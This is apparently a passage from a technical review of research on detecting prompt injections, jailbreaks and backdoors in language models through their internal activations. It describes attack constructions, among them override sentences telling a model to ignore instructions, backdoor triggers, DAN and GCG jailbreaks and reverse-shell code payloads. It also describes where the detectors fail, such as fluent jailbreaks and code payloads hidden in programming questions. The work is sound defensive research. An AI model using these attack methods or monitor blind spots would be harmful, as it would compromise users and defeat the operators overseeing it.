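Ball and colleagues report that jailbreaks weaken the harm signal, which is harder to reconcile with Mohammad and Bayazıt's report that jailbreaks produce it unusually early. The data used to fit the harm directions could explain the difference. Ball and colleagues derived their direction from plain questions, so a disguised request can score low on it. Mohammad and Bayazıt used WildGuardMix, which contains jailbreaks as well as plain requests. A direction fitted to jailbreaks labelled as harmful can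 capture features of the disguise, and the disguise itself will then raise the score.

Differences in measures and data can therefore explain most of the disagreement, but nobody has confirmed this by applying the different measures to the same prompts and model. Such a test would need harmful and harmless requests, each written both plainly and in jailbreak format. If harmless requests in jailbreak format had the same layer profile as real jailbreaks, the mark would come from the format. None of these studies reports profiles for all four combinations or measures displacement between layers, which Min and colleagues use to detect jailbreaks and other attacks.

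## Can the path of a model's predictions reveal a prompt injection?

Prompt injections allow a cleaner experiment than jailbreaks do. A researcher can take a multiple-choice question, add an instruction to give a particular wrong answer, and compare the model's predictions at each layer with and without the instruction. The rest of the prompt stays the same, and the researcher knows which answer the attacker wants. If the injection works, the probability of that answer should start to rise at some layer.

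### Outlier detection on answer probabilities

The idea comes from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. The experiment ran Pythia-12B on nine multiple-choice tasks. The attack was a single sentence at the end of the prompt, telling the model to ignore all other instructions and print a randomly chosen wrong answer. Detection took four steps:

1. At every layer, use the tuned lens to read the log-probability of each possible answer. If there are only two answers, take the difference between them.
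2. Join the numbers from all the layers into one vector. With 36 layers and four answers, it has 144 numbers.
3. Fit an outlier detector to vectors from clean prompts only.
4. Score new prompts, some clean and some with the injection.

The detector is fitted without any examples of attacks, so it can't learn what this attack looks like. The detectors come from the software library scikit-learn, whose guide *Novelty and Outlier Detection* calls this set-up novelty detection.

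Suppose a five-layer model answers a yes-or-no question, and the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" is 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1.2, and 2.0 across the layers. If a prompt injection pushes the model toward "no", the values might instead be 0, −0.3, −2, −5, and −7. A clean question whose correct answer is "no" also ends with a negative value, so the sign alone can't reveal an injection. The detector has to detect whether the values are unusually far from zero or fall unusually early.

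An isolation forest looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest. It picks one of the numbers in the vector at random, cuts the data at a random value, and repeats this on each part until every point is alone. A point far from the others usually needs only a few cuts. The forest consists of many such random trees, and the score is

$$s(x)=2^{-\bar t(x)/c}$$

where $\bar t(x)$ is the average number of cuts needed to isolate $x$, and $c$ is the number expected for a typical point. A typical point scores 0.5, and one that needs half as many cuts scores about 0.71.

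The local outlier factor compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are:

$$\text{LOF}(x)=\frac{\text{average density around the neighbours of }x}{\text{density around }x}$$

If the neighbours are typically 1 unit from their own neighbours but $x$ is 3 units from them, the factor is about 3. In a sparser region, where all the points are 3 units apart, the factor is about 1. This adjustment for local spacing is useful when some kinds of clean prompt vary more than others. The AUROCs below are for the local outlier factor, which did at least as well as the isolation forest on eight of the nine tasks.

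| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | One middle layer | Correct answers, clean → injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0.0% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 60.7% → 6.5% |
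| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 72.8% → 31.7% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 | F1 of 0.40 → 0.06 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |

The "one middle layer" column is a baseline that ignores the path and applies a variant of Mahalanobis distance to the hidden state at that layer. The path of predictions beat it on one task, lost on two and tied on six. The results show that injections can be detected from inside the model, but not that following its predictions across layers is the best way to do it. The two methods might work better together, since one uses the full hidden state at one layer and the other uses a few numbers from every layer.

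### The same test on Llama

In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026), Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 and on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They added a tenth task, the logic puzzles in LogiQA, and a compact lens with far fewer parameters to train. The average AUROCs below are again for the local outlier factor. The easy tasks are the first five in the table above.

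| Lens | Tasks | GPT-2 | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Five easy ones | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Compact trained lens | Five easy ones | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Full tuned lens | Five easy ones | 0.992 | 0.997 | – |
| Logit lens | All ten | 0.844 | 0.920 | 0.862 |
| Compact trained lens | All ten | 0.834 | 0.893 | 0.889 |
| Full tuned lens | All ten | 0.846 | 0.898 | – |

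Every trained lens reached at least 0.99 on the easy tasks, but so did the logit lens, which needs no training. Pettyjohn and colleagues conclude that the large gap in the 2023 results appears specific to Pythia. That is plausible, but the prompts also differed, as only the 2023 ones included worked examples.

All the lenses did worse on the knowledge tasks (both ARC sets, SciQ and LogiQA). In the 70B model, the trained lens did better on these tasks, scoring 0.80 against 0.68 on ARC-Easy and 0.67 against 0.56 on SciQ. However, these figures come from only 200 examples per task, and in the 8B model the logit lens had the higher average across all ten tasks.

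Neither experiment establishes that an injection disturbs the model's intermediate computation before it disturbs the output, because the detector receives all the layers at once. Pettyjohn and colleagues nevertheless describe the 2023 experiment as showing this order. In the 2026 version, the vector includes the model's final answer probabilities. A detector could therefore do well on the easy tasks by picking up only unusually high confidence in the final answer, and neither study reports how well a detector would do with the final probabilities alone.

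### When does an injection change the path?

Detection may have been weak on knowledge tasks because the injection often failed there. When an injection fails, the model's predictions may follow much the same path as they would without it. SciQ fits this explanation, since Pythia still answered 62.6% of the injected questions correctly. But detection doesn't closely track how often the injection succeeds. On SST-2, detection was perfect even though about half the answers were still correct.

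The Llama results don't settle the matter. The 70B model switched to the planted answer on 100% of examples in the median task, so the attack practically always worked on at least six of the ten tasks. Six tasks are outside the knowledge group, so the four knowledge tasks could still be the ones where it sometimes failed.

The answer options are another possible explanation. In BoolQ they are always "yes" and "no", so clean prompts produce similar paths and a planted answer stands out. In SciQ they might be "sodium" and "helium" for one question and "glacier" and "volcano" for the next. The log-probabilities of such different words vary a lot even on clean prompts, and the boost from an injection may fall within that range. Someone could test this by replacing the options with the letters A to D.

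The results on MC-TACO show that a path can look fairly ordinary even when the injection has a large effect. The model's F1 score fell sharply. The hidden state at one middle layer separated clean from injected prompts perfectly, but the path of answer probabilities reached only 0.68. The injection had clearly changed the hidden states, but mostly in ways that had little effect on those few probabilities.

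A perfect score also doesn't prove that the detector identified an attempt to take over the model, because neither experiment added a harmless sentence to the clean prompts for comparison. Even a remark such as "my brother thinks the answer is no", which doesn't instruct the model to do anything, might raise the probability of "no" at many layers.

### From multiple choice to an inbox

A multiple-choice test is very different from the work of an agent that reads email or web pages. The method needs a fixed list of answers, whereas an email assistant can write anything or call a tool. Each detector also learned what was normal from a single task's prompts, and every attack used the same sentence in the same place. Real inboxes are more varied and contain many legitimate instructions, such as "please send the report".

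In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) show that fixed templates are much easier to resist than attacks people write for a particular target. They ran a public contest in which 839 participants tried to make a simulated email assistant send an unauthorised message. One successful entry reads like a hurried note from a colleague. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, followed fewer than 5% of the attacks in earlier benchmarks but 32% of those from the contest.

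Detectors have a similar problem with unfamiliar attacks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-evaluated injection detectors for agents and found that each one missed whole classes of injection outside its training distribution. Injections that asked for an unrelated, harmless task were the hardest to detect. One detector caught 93% of them, the next best 39%, and the others 20% at most. The multiple-choice experiments contain no attacks of this kind, because every injection asks for a wrong answer to the user's own question.

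### Comparing the model before and after it reads

TaskTracker, a detector from Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, works without a list of answers. It records a hidden state when the model has read only the user's task, and another when it has also read the outside text:

$$\delta_\ell=h_\ell(\text{task and outside text})-h_\ell(\text{task alone})$$

TaskTracker takes both hidden states from the same layer, so their difference doesn't measure movement between layers. For each one, a short template prompts the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, and TaskTracker reads the hidden state at the last token before the model replies. A linear probe then classifies the difference as clean or injected. Using the user's own task as the baseline should remove much of the variation between users.

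Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the probes on harmless injected tasks, such as trivia questions, and tested them on injected jailbreaks, malicious requests and coding tasks. The best layer reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 in all six models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. In the 70B Llama model, the AUROC rose from 0.668 at layer 0 to 0.994 at layer 15, then fell to 0.933 at layer 79.

A harder test shows where the model starts to distinguish an instruction from a mere question. The injected texts told the model to answer a question, while the clean texts contained the same question as part of the prose, along the lines of "you may be wondering what the capital of France is". These are the AUROCs for the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3:

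| Clean texts | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 15 | Layer 23 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 0.724 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Same questions in natural prose | 0.618 | 0.577 | 0.989 | 0.997 | 0.994 |

At layer 7, the probe was nearly perfect on the main test but little better than guessing on the harder one, probably because it was responding to the presence of a question or request. By layer 15, it could detect whether a request was directed at the model. A detector that raised an alarm at the first unusual layer would therefore risk flagging harmless questions.

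Each probe uses only one layer, so TaskTracker doesn't follow a path through the layers. A more complex version that combined all the layers did worse, with an AUROC of 0.932 in Mistral 7B, compared with 0.999 for the best single layer. The two versions used different training methods, so the extra layers may not be the cause of the lower score.

On the main test, TaskTracker scored 0.996, slightly ahead of two text classifiers, Microsoft's Prompt Shields at 0.988 and Meta's Prompt Guard at 0.974. On a more varied private dataset, with long documents, several languages and synthetic emails, TaskTracker fell to 0.934, behind Prompt Shields at 0.959. Retraining TaskTracker on similar data raised its score to 0.989. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports a more modest result for a different activation probe, which caught 68.2% of injections in outside text at a false-positive rate of 3.5%. A language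 model acting as judge caught 46.0% at the same false-positive rate.

### Is the instruction present, or has it taken over?

Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that TaskTracker responds to instructions the model is likely to follow. They had Mixtral summarise ordinary chatbot conversations, which contain many instructions that aren't meant for it. The version of TaskTracker that combines layers gave clean texts an average score of 0.55 and injected texts 1.57. The conversations scored 1.15 when the prompt only described them as conversations, but 0.54 when it firmly told the model to ignore any instructions in them.

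However, the researchers also found that TaskTracker gave injections about the same score whether the model carried them out or ignored them. A high score therefore seems to show that the model has registered an instruction, but not that it will obey. The researchers acknowledge that it's unclear whether the signal reflects the meaning of the tasks or structural features of the text.

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested this distinction on five other methods that read a model's internal values. They used two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, with 2,000 injections each, and compared successful and failed attacks with the same 1,000 harmless prompts. The contrast is clearest for Attention Tracker, which measures whether attention shifts away from the user's instruction, and PIShield, a probe trained to recognise prompts that contain an injection.

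| Method and model | AUROC, successful attacks | AUROC, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker, Qwen | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Attention Tracker, Gemma | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield, Qwen | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| PIShield, Gemma | 0.821 | 0.980 |

PIShield was best at detecting the attacks that failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that the model can easily recognise and reject a blatant injection. The successful and failed attacks may also differ in wording, length or type, so the scores don't prove that the methods measure whether the model recognises an injection and how much the injection influences it.

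The detector in *BASIS* (2026) gave similar results. On Qwen3-8B, it had a perfect AUROC for telling whether an injection was present. According to Gupta and Tembey, the same score had an AUROC of only 0.707 across six models for predicting which injections would succeed. Detecting injections is enough for an operator who wants to block every suspicious document, but an operator who wants to know whether an agent has been compromised needs to tell which injections succeed.

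### TaskTracker in the email contest

TaskTracker was one of the defences in the LLMail-Inject contest, which several of TaskTracker's developers helped to run. Participants knew how each defence worked, so the contest was a much harder test for the defences than a fixed test set. The figures for teams come from the setting with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, where the attacker had to extract a profit forecast from another email. The average number of attempts covers all settings in the first phase and counts only teams that succeeded.

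| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded | Average attempts before success | Attacks caught, phase 1 | Attacks caught, phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60–68% | 43–49% |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76–95% | 90–99.8% |
| Language model as judge | 32% | 506 | 99% | 97% |

For the last two columns, Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran each detector on every attack that had made the assistant call its email tool. The ranges cover different versions of a detector. Many of these attacks targeted other defences, so the high detection rates overstate how well TaskTracker would do against someone trying to evade it. The share of teams that got past it is a better measure of how it would do against such an attacker.

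TaskTracker used the hidden states of Microsoft's open Phi models, even when the assistant was GPT-4o-mini. An operator can therefore use it to screen text for a closed model, but it then measures how a different model processes the email. On 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron, two versions of TaskTracker wrongly flagged 4.0% and 5.7%, the judge wrongly flagged 5.0%, and the text classifier flagged none.

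## Can one detector cover several kinds of attack?

Many of the detectors described so far target one kind of attack and learn from labelled examples of it. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), which Min and colleagues published in April 2026, uses the same procedure for backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections, and learns only from ordinary inputs. It is the most direct test of the idea that manipulated inputs cause abnormal changes between layers, because it uses only displacement. Min and colleagues tested it on four open models: Llama-3-8B (32 layers), Qwen2.5-7B (28), Gemma-2-9B (42) and Qwen2.5-14B (48).

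### How the algorithm works

LCF inspects a prompt once, before the model has written any of its answer:

1. Record the hidden state of the prompt's last token after every layer.
2. Subtract each hidden state from the next one to get the displacements.
3. Compare each displacement with those of ordinary inputs at the same layer, and turn the difference into one score per layer.
4. Combine the layer scores into a single distance, $D$.
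5. If $D$ exceeds a threshold, withhold the answer and show a fixed message. Otherwise, let the model answer as usual.

The score for one layer is

$$s_\ell=\left\lVert\frac{\delta_\ell-\mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}\right\rVert,\qquad \delta_\ell=h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell$$

where $\delta_\ell$ is the displacement, and $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the average and standard deviation of each of its numbers over 200 calibration examples. The division applies to each number separately. This is a simplified Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between dimensions, since 200 examples are far too few to estimate how every pair of 4,096 numbers varies together.

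A displacement with only two numbers shows why the scaling matters:

| | First number | Second number | Combined length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal displacement | 1.0 | 0.1 | |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.05 | |
| New displacement | 1.2 | 0.4 | |
| Raw deviation | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Scaled deviation | 0.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The second number normally varies by only about 0.05, so a change of 0.3 is six times its usual variation. The raw deviation of 0.36 doesn't show this, and it looks unremarkable because the first number often varies by 0.5. A new displacement of (1.36, 0.1) would have the same raw deviation but a scaled deviation of only 0.72. According to Min and colleagues, the most informative anomalies occur in dimensions that hardly vary on ordinary inputs.

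One unusual value affects the score much less in a real model. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 values per displacement, so normal variation gives an ordinary input a score of about 64, the square root of 4,096. A single value six standard deviations from its average would raise that to only about 64.3. An input therefore has to change many values, or a few by a very large amount, to stand out.

The typical score differs from layer to layer, so LCF standardises each one. A standardised score $z_\ell$ of 2 means that the layer's score is two standard deviations above its average on ordinary inputs. The fourth step combines these values:

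$$D=\sqrt{(z-\bar z)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(z-\bar z)}$$

Here $z$ lists the standardised scores of all the layers, $\bar z$ is the ordinary average and $\hat\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix, which records how the scores vary together. Suppose two layers have a correlation of 0.8, so their scores usually rise and fall together. An input that scores 2 at both layers has a $D$ of 2.1, but an input that scores 2 at one and −2 at the other has a $D$ of 6.3 because it breaks the usual relationship.

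With 48 layers, the covariance matrix has 1,176 distinct entries, which is a lot to estimate from 200 examples. Some combinations of layers will barely vary in the sample by chance, and inverting the matrix then gives those combinations far too much weight. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage reduces this problem by mixing the measured matrix $S$ with a very simple one:

$$\hat\Sigma=(1-\rho)S+\rho\,m I$$

In the simple matrix $mI$, the layers vary independently and all have the same variance, $m$, which is the average of the measured variances. The method calculates $\rho$, the weight on this matrix, from the data to minimise the expected error, and $\rho$ tends to fall with more data. In the two-layer example, a $\rho$ of 0.25 would lower the correlation from 0.8 to 0.6. The $D$ of the input that breaks the relationship would fall from 6.3 to 4.5, while the other input's $D$ would hardly change.

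LCF detects unusual displacements in general, so a high $D$ doesn't by itself show that the hidden state jumped abruptly. A layer that moves the hidden state much less than usual also deviates from the average displacement. $D$ can even rise because a layer's displacement is closer to the average than ordinary ones are, which makes that layer's score unusually low.

Min and colleagues choose the threshold using a leave-one-out procedure. For each of the 200 calibration examples, they recalculate the covariance matrix from the other 199 and then score the example left out. Otherwise, each example would help define the pattern used to judge it and would look too ordinary. They set the threshold so that 10% of the 200 scores exceed it.

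On new ordinary inputs, the false-positive rate was about 12% to 22%, depending on the test, rather than the intended 10%. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to random variation in a sample of 200, but that should push the rate below 10% about as often as above it, and the average was above 10% for every model. The procedure may be partly responsible. As they describe it, they leave each example out only when recalculating the covariance matrix, so it still contributes to $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$. New inputs don't contribute to either, so they would look slightly more unusual.

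### Backdoors

Min and colleagues trained 56 backdoored models, one for each combination of the four base models, seven kinds of trigger and two hidden behaviours. The hidden behaviours were refusing harmless requests and replying "You are stupid!" The triggers included the word "BadMagic", the phrase "Current year: 2024" and a switch to archaic prose. Without a detector, the triggers worked 78–100% of the time.

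| Model | Triggers that still worked, two models excluded | Triggers that still worked, all models | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |

The two excluded models are versions of Llama and Qwen2.5-14B trained to insult users in response to any of several triggers. The detector missed about 77% of triggered prompts in each. Min and colleagues exclude them because both models produced backdoor-like outputs even on ordinary inputs, whereas LCF relies on a backdoor staying hidden until something triggers it. The exclusion is defensible, since ordinary testing might well expose a model that insults users without being triggered. But LCF alone would have given an operator little protection from either model, so the averages that include them are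 also informative.

The detector only partly caught some other backdoors. In Llama, 30% of prompts that combined several triggers still produced a refusal, as did 12% of those containing only "BadMagic". In Qwen2.5-14B, 10% of prompts with the date trigger still produced the insult, even though the best single layer separated date-trigger prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.989. Combining all the layers diluted the strong signal from a few.

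A single layer can do much worse, though, if it is the wrong one. Min and colleagues compared LCF with a version that reads only the third-from-last layer. On Qwen2.5-7B, the single-layer version missed 14.2% of triggers on average, compared with 0.9% for LCF, and for one backdoor it missed 70% while LCF missed 0%. On Gemma-2, it did slightly better than LCF, missing 0.1% against 0.7%. The single-layer version also raised fewer false alarms on average in all four models. The main benefit of combining layers is therefore not having to guess in advance which one will be useful.

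*Watch the Weights* (2025) reports far fewer false alarms with a more specialised monitor, which follows the directions in which fine-tuning changed a model's weights. After calibration on ordinary conversations, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered prompts in backdoored models, with a false-positive rate below 1%. The two studies used different backdoored models and different ordinary prompts, so their rates aren't directly comparable. The monitor also depends on a change made by fine-tuning, and an injection into an unmodified model involves no such change.

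The backdoors in these tests may be easier to detect than some others, because they all make the model produce an insult or a stock refusal. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) covers models of 1 to 24 billion parameters that continue an English text in French or German after a three-word Latin trigger. The models' developers planted the trigger during pretraining, not fine-tuning.

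Lasnier and colleagues listed the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most for ordinary text in the target language. Of all the heads on either list, 18–43% were on both, compared with less than 1% expected by chance. The trigger evidently works largely through components that the model uses anyway. Lasnier and colleagues warn that a detector of abnormal activity could miss such backdoors, although they did not test such a detector.

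### Jailbreaks and plain harmful requests

For the jailbreak tests, Min and colleagues used the four models without backdoors and calibrated LCF on 200 ordinary instructions. They tested 200 GCG prompts, 50 DAN prompts and 50 prompts with softer role-play, such as a request to comply for a creative exercise. They also tested 100 harmful requests with no jailbreak. These are the shares flagged:

| Input | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
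|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmful request alone | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Ordinary instruction | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

In Llama, the jailbreak wording clearly matters, since LCF flagged harmful requests without it only about twice as often as ordinary instructions. In Qwen2.5-14B, the wording makes little difference, because LCF flagged 92% of harmful requests that contained no jailbreak. Min and colleagues conclude that the larger model represents harmful content more distinctly. Their calibration examples suggest that it may instead distinguish subjects better, since breaking the law is also an unusual subject compared with those of typical instructions.

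Harmless questions on equally unusual subjects would help to decide between these explanations, but the tests include none. They also include no harmless questions in jailbreak format. The results don't show whether each jailbreak worked, so the detection rates cover all attempts, including any that failed.

### Injections in emails and code questions

The injection tests use BIPIA, a benchmark of tasks with instructions hidden in the material the model has to process. Min and colleagues took 100 emails and 100 programming questions and made three versions of each: a clean one, one with a text payload and one with a code payload. The text payloads set an unrelated, harmless task, and the code payloads contain malicious code. For each test, they calibrated LCF on 80 clean examples of the same kind and tested it on the other 20, then rotated the groups until they had tested all 100.

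In one example, an email to David mentions a payment of $600, and the user asks how much Josh paid. On Llama, the clean version has a $D$ of 3.52, below the threshold of 5.15. Adding an instruction to ignore the question and answer in a cipher raises the score to 19.02. Adding code that opens a connection to a remote server instead raises it only to 8.41. LCF flags both, but the harmless cipher scores more than twice as high as the dangerous code because the score measures how unusual an input's displacements are, not how much harm it could do.

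LCF flagged every text payload, in both settings and all four models. It also flagged every code payload in an email, where code looks out of place. Malicious code was harder to detect in a programming question:

| Model | Code payloads flagged in programming questions |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% |

In one case that LCF missed in Llama, the question contains a Python error and the payload opens a command shell to another computer. The clean question scored 4.24 and the version with the payload scored 3.65, so adding the malicious code made the prompt look more ordinary. Min and colleagues suggest that the smaller models can't fully distinguish injected code from the harmless code around it.

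The detection rates don't show whether the models would have obeyed the instructions. Gupta and Tembey report that probes on another model, Qwen3-8B, detected injections with AUROCs of 0.96–0.98, but probes trained to predict whether an injection would succeed reached only 0.83–0.89.

Injected prompts are also longer than clean ones, so Min and colleagues checked whether length could explain the differences in $D$. For each pair of prompts, they compared the increase in length with the increase in $D$. The correlation was negative in all eight combinations of model and setting, from −0.17 to −0.67, so longer payloads tended to raise $D$ less.

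They used the same data to estimate the size of the effect with length held constant. In one passage they write that it was 3 to 7 times as large as the raw effect, and in another 3 to 5 times, but their own figures give about 1.5 to 5.2 times. This correction doesn't change the conclusion that the effect isn't simply due to longer prompts scoring higher.

The check doesn't rule out other explanations, because every injected prompt has something added and no clean prompt does. In both printed examples, a bracketed label in capitals introduces an instruction to the assistant. LCF might respond partly to the label, or to any sentence that doesn't fit the email. Adding a harmless sentence of the same length, with and without the label, would test this.

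Surface features have explained strong results elsewhere. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) examines a probe for injections on the screen of an agent operating a computer. The probe had an AUROC of 0.998, but it got the same score in a control with scrambled content. It had passed other checks, including one with shuffled training labels, and a check on length alone wouldn't have ruled out the problem either.

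The tests for the three kinds of attack use the same procedure but different calibration data and thresholds. Min and colleagues report that a general set of instructions did not work as calibration data for emails or programming questions, so they calibrated on each separately. An assistant that answers questions, reads email and reviews code would need either several calibrations or a mixed one. A mixed set might make some attacks look less unusual because it would include more kinds of normal behaviour, but the tests don't cover this case.

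### How much do labelled attacks help?

LLMScan is another detector meant to cover many kinds of misbehaviour, but it learns from examples of each. In Zhang, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *LLMScan*, the method intervenes in the model's processing and measures how much changes:

1. Skip one layer at a time, and record how much this changes the score of the first token of the answer.
2. Replace one token of the prompt at a time with a dash, and record how much this changes selected attention scores.
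3. Summarise the effects of all the tokens with five statistics, such as their average and spread.
4. Give these five numbers and the effect of every layer to a small neural network, trained on labelled examples of normal behaviour and one kind of misbehaviour.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on lies, jailbreaks, toxic replies and backdoors, and reported average AUROCs above 0.98. Layer effects were more informative than token effects in 39 of the 52 tests comparing the two. Skipping a layer shows whether that layer matters for the answer, whereas measuring displacement shows only how the layer changed the hidden state.

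Min and colleagues ran both detectors on their jailbreak prompts. Each entry gives the AUROC for LCF, then for LLMScan:

| Input | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| GCG | 0.86 / 1.00 | 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 1.00 |
| Role-play | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
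| Harmful request alone | 0.65 / 0.99 | 0.81 / 0.99 | 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.98 |

LLMScan did at least as well as LCF in every case, with an average gap ranging from 0.16 in Llama to 0.03 in Qwen2.5-14B. The gap was largest for harmful requests with no jailbreak. The models therefore process these requests differently from ordinary ones, but LCF detects only part of that difference in the smaller models.

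The comparison is close to a best case for LLMScan, which was trained on examples of each attack, while LCF had no attack examples. Min and colleagues trained a separate LLMScan classifier for each model and attack on 70% of the prompts and tested it on the rest, so the test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts. For DAN and role-play, the test included only about 15 jailbreaks. The results don't show how well LLMScan would detect an attack missing from its training data.

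LLMScan also requires far more computation than LCF. It runs the model 65 to 113 times for each prompt, which took about 5 to 25 seconds depending on the hardware. LCF needs no extra runs, and it reduced throughput by less than 0.1% on the two models where Min and colleagues measured it.

A single detector can also learn from several kinds of labelled attack. *SALLIE* (2026) describes one that groups jailbreaks and prompt injections, in both text and images, into one "malicious" class. It scores selected layers in one run of the model and combines the results. In tests on seven open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the multi-layer detector in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* stayed above 94% accuracy under adversarial attacks. Both detectors still depend on which attacks researchers include, whereas LCF depends on whether its calibration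 examples represent ordinary use.

### Do different attacks appear at different depths?

Min and colleagues propose that each kind of attack causes its largest anomalies in a different band of layers. They place jailbreaks in the early layers because of their strange wording, injections in the middle layers because they compete with the user's task, and backdoors in the late layers because the model is finalizing its output there. They describe the evidence as preliminary, and their figures support the pattern only loosely.

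For each injection test, they list the layers where the payload raised the standardised score most. These are the top layers, counted from 0:

| Model | Text payload, email | Text payload, programming question | Code payload, email | Code payload, programming question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (32 layers) | 9 | **26** | 9 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | 16 | **27** | 13 | 18 |
| Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) | 18 | 22 | 16 | 18 |
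| Qwen2.5-14B (48 layers) | **41** | **47** | 23 | 31 |

The bold entries are in the last third of the model. They include three of the four tests with a text payload in a programming question, and in both Qwen models the top layer for that test is the last one. Half of the text-payload results therefore fall in the band expected for backdoors. Code payloads fit the middle band better.

The best layer for detecting a backdoor was in the last third of the network in 34 of the 56 backdoored models, in the middle third in 19 and in the first third in 3. It depended a good deal on the base model. The best layer was in the last third for 11 of Gemma's 14 backdoors but for only 4 of Llama's, where it was most often in the middle third.

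The three bands also come from different measurements. For backdoors, Min and colleagues use the AUROC of each layer's score. For jailbreaks, they look for the largest standardised scores, and for injections, the largest increase in score from the clean to the injected version of a prompt. A layer can have a large average increase without having the best AUROC if its scores vary a lot.

Only some kinds of jailbreak may produce anomalies in the early layers. Anomalies peaked in layers 0–5 for GCG and DAN prompts, layers 3–12 for softer role-play, and layers 12–23 for harmful requests with no jailbreak. The more a prompt reads like ordinary text, the later its anomaly appears. This fits the explanation that strange wording causes the early anomalies, but it also means a fluent jailbreak might not produce one.

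It helps explain why Nikolenko and colleagues, whose harmful prompts were mostly plain requests, emphasised intermediate layers. Hoffend's jailbreak signal peaks late, which doesn't fit the early band, but that signal isn't based on displacements.

Research on other models suggests that no single band of layers is best for detecting injections either. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, to detect whether an agent had just read an injection in a tool's output. The best probe was at layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, layer 18 of 64 in Qwen3.5-27B and layer 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2. In four of the other models, it was in later layers. The study used hidden states, not displacements, so the best depths may differ for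 LCF, but the variation within the Qwen3.5 family makes a universal middle band unlikely.

The depth also depends on whether researchers look for the presence of an injection or its influence on the answer. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied five models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In Qwen3-4B, a probe distinguished attacks from harmless questions with at least 80% accuracy at every layer. They then took runs in which the model obeyed an attack and replaced the last prompt token's hidden state with the average from runs in which it resisted. Replacing it in an early layer had little effect. Across the models, replacing it at 63–91% of the depth was most likely to stop the model from obeying.

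When Wen and colleagues put BIPIA payloads directly into the user's message, replacement had the most effect at layer 24 of 36. It stopped the model from obeying in 70% of cases there, compared with 13% for random vectors of the same size. The result doesn't clearly extend to instructions hidden in retrieved documents, for which their replacement did no better than a random vector.

Similarly, researchers may find backdoors at different depths because they examine different tokens. Lasnier and colleagues looked at the trigger's own tokens in the language-switching models and found that information about the trigger forms at 7.5–25% of the depth. LCF reads the last token of the prompt, which the trigger's influence may reach only in later layers.

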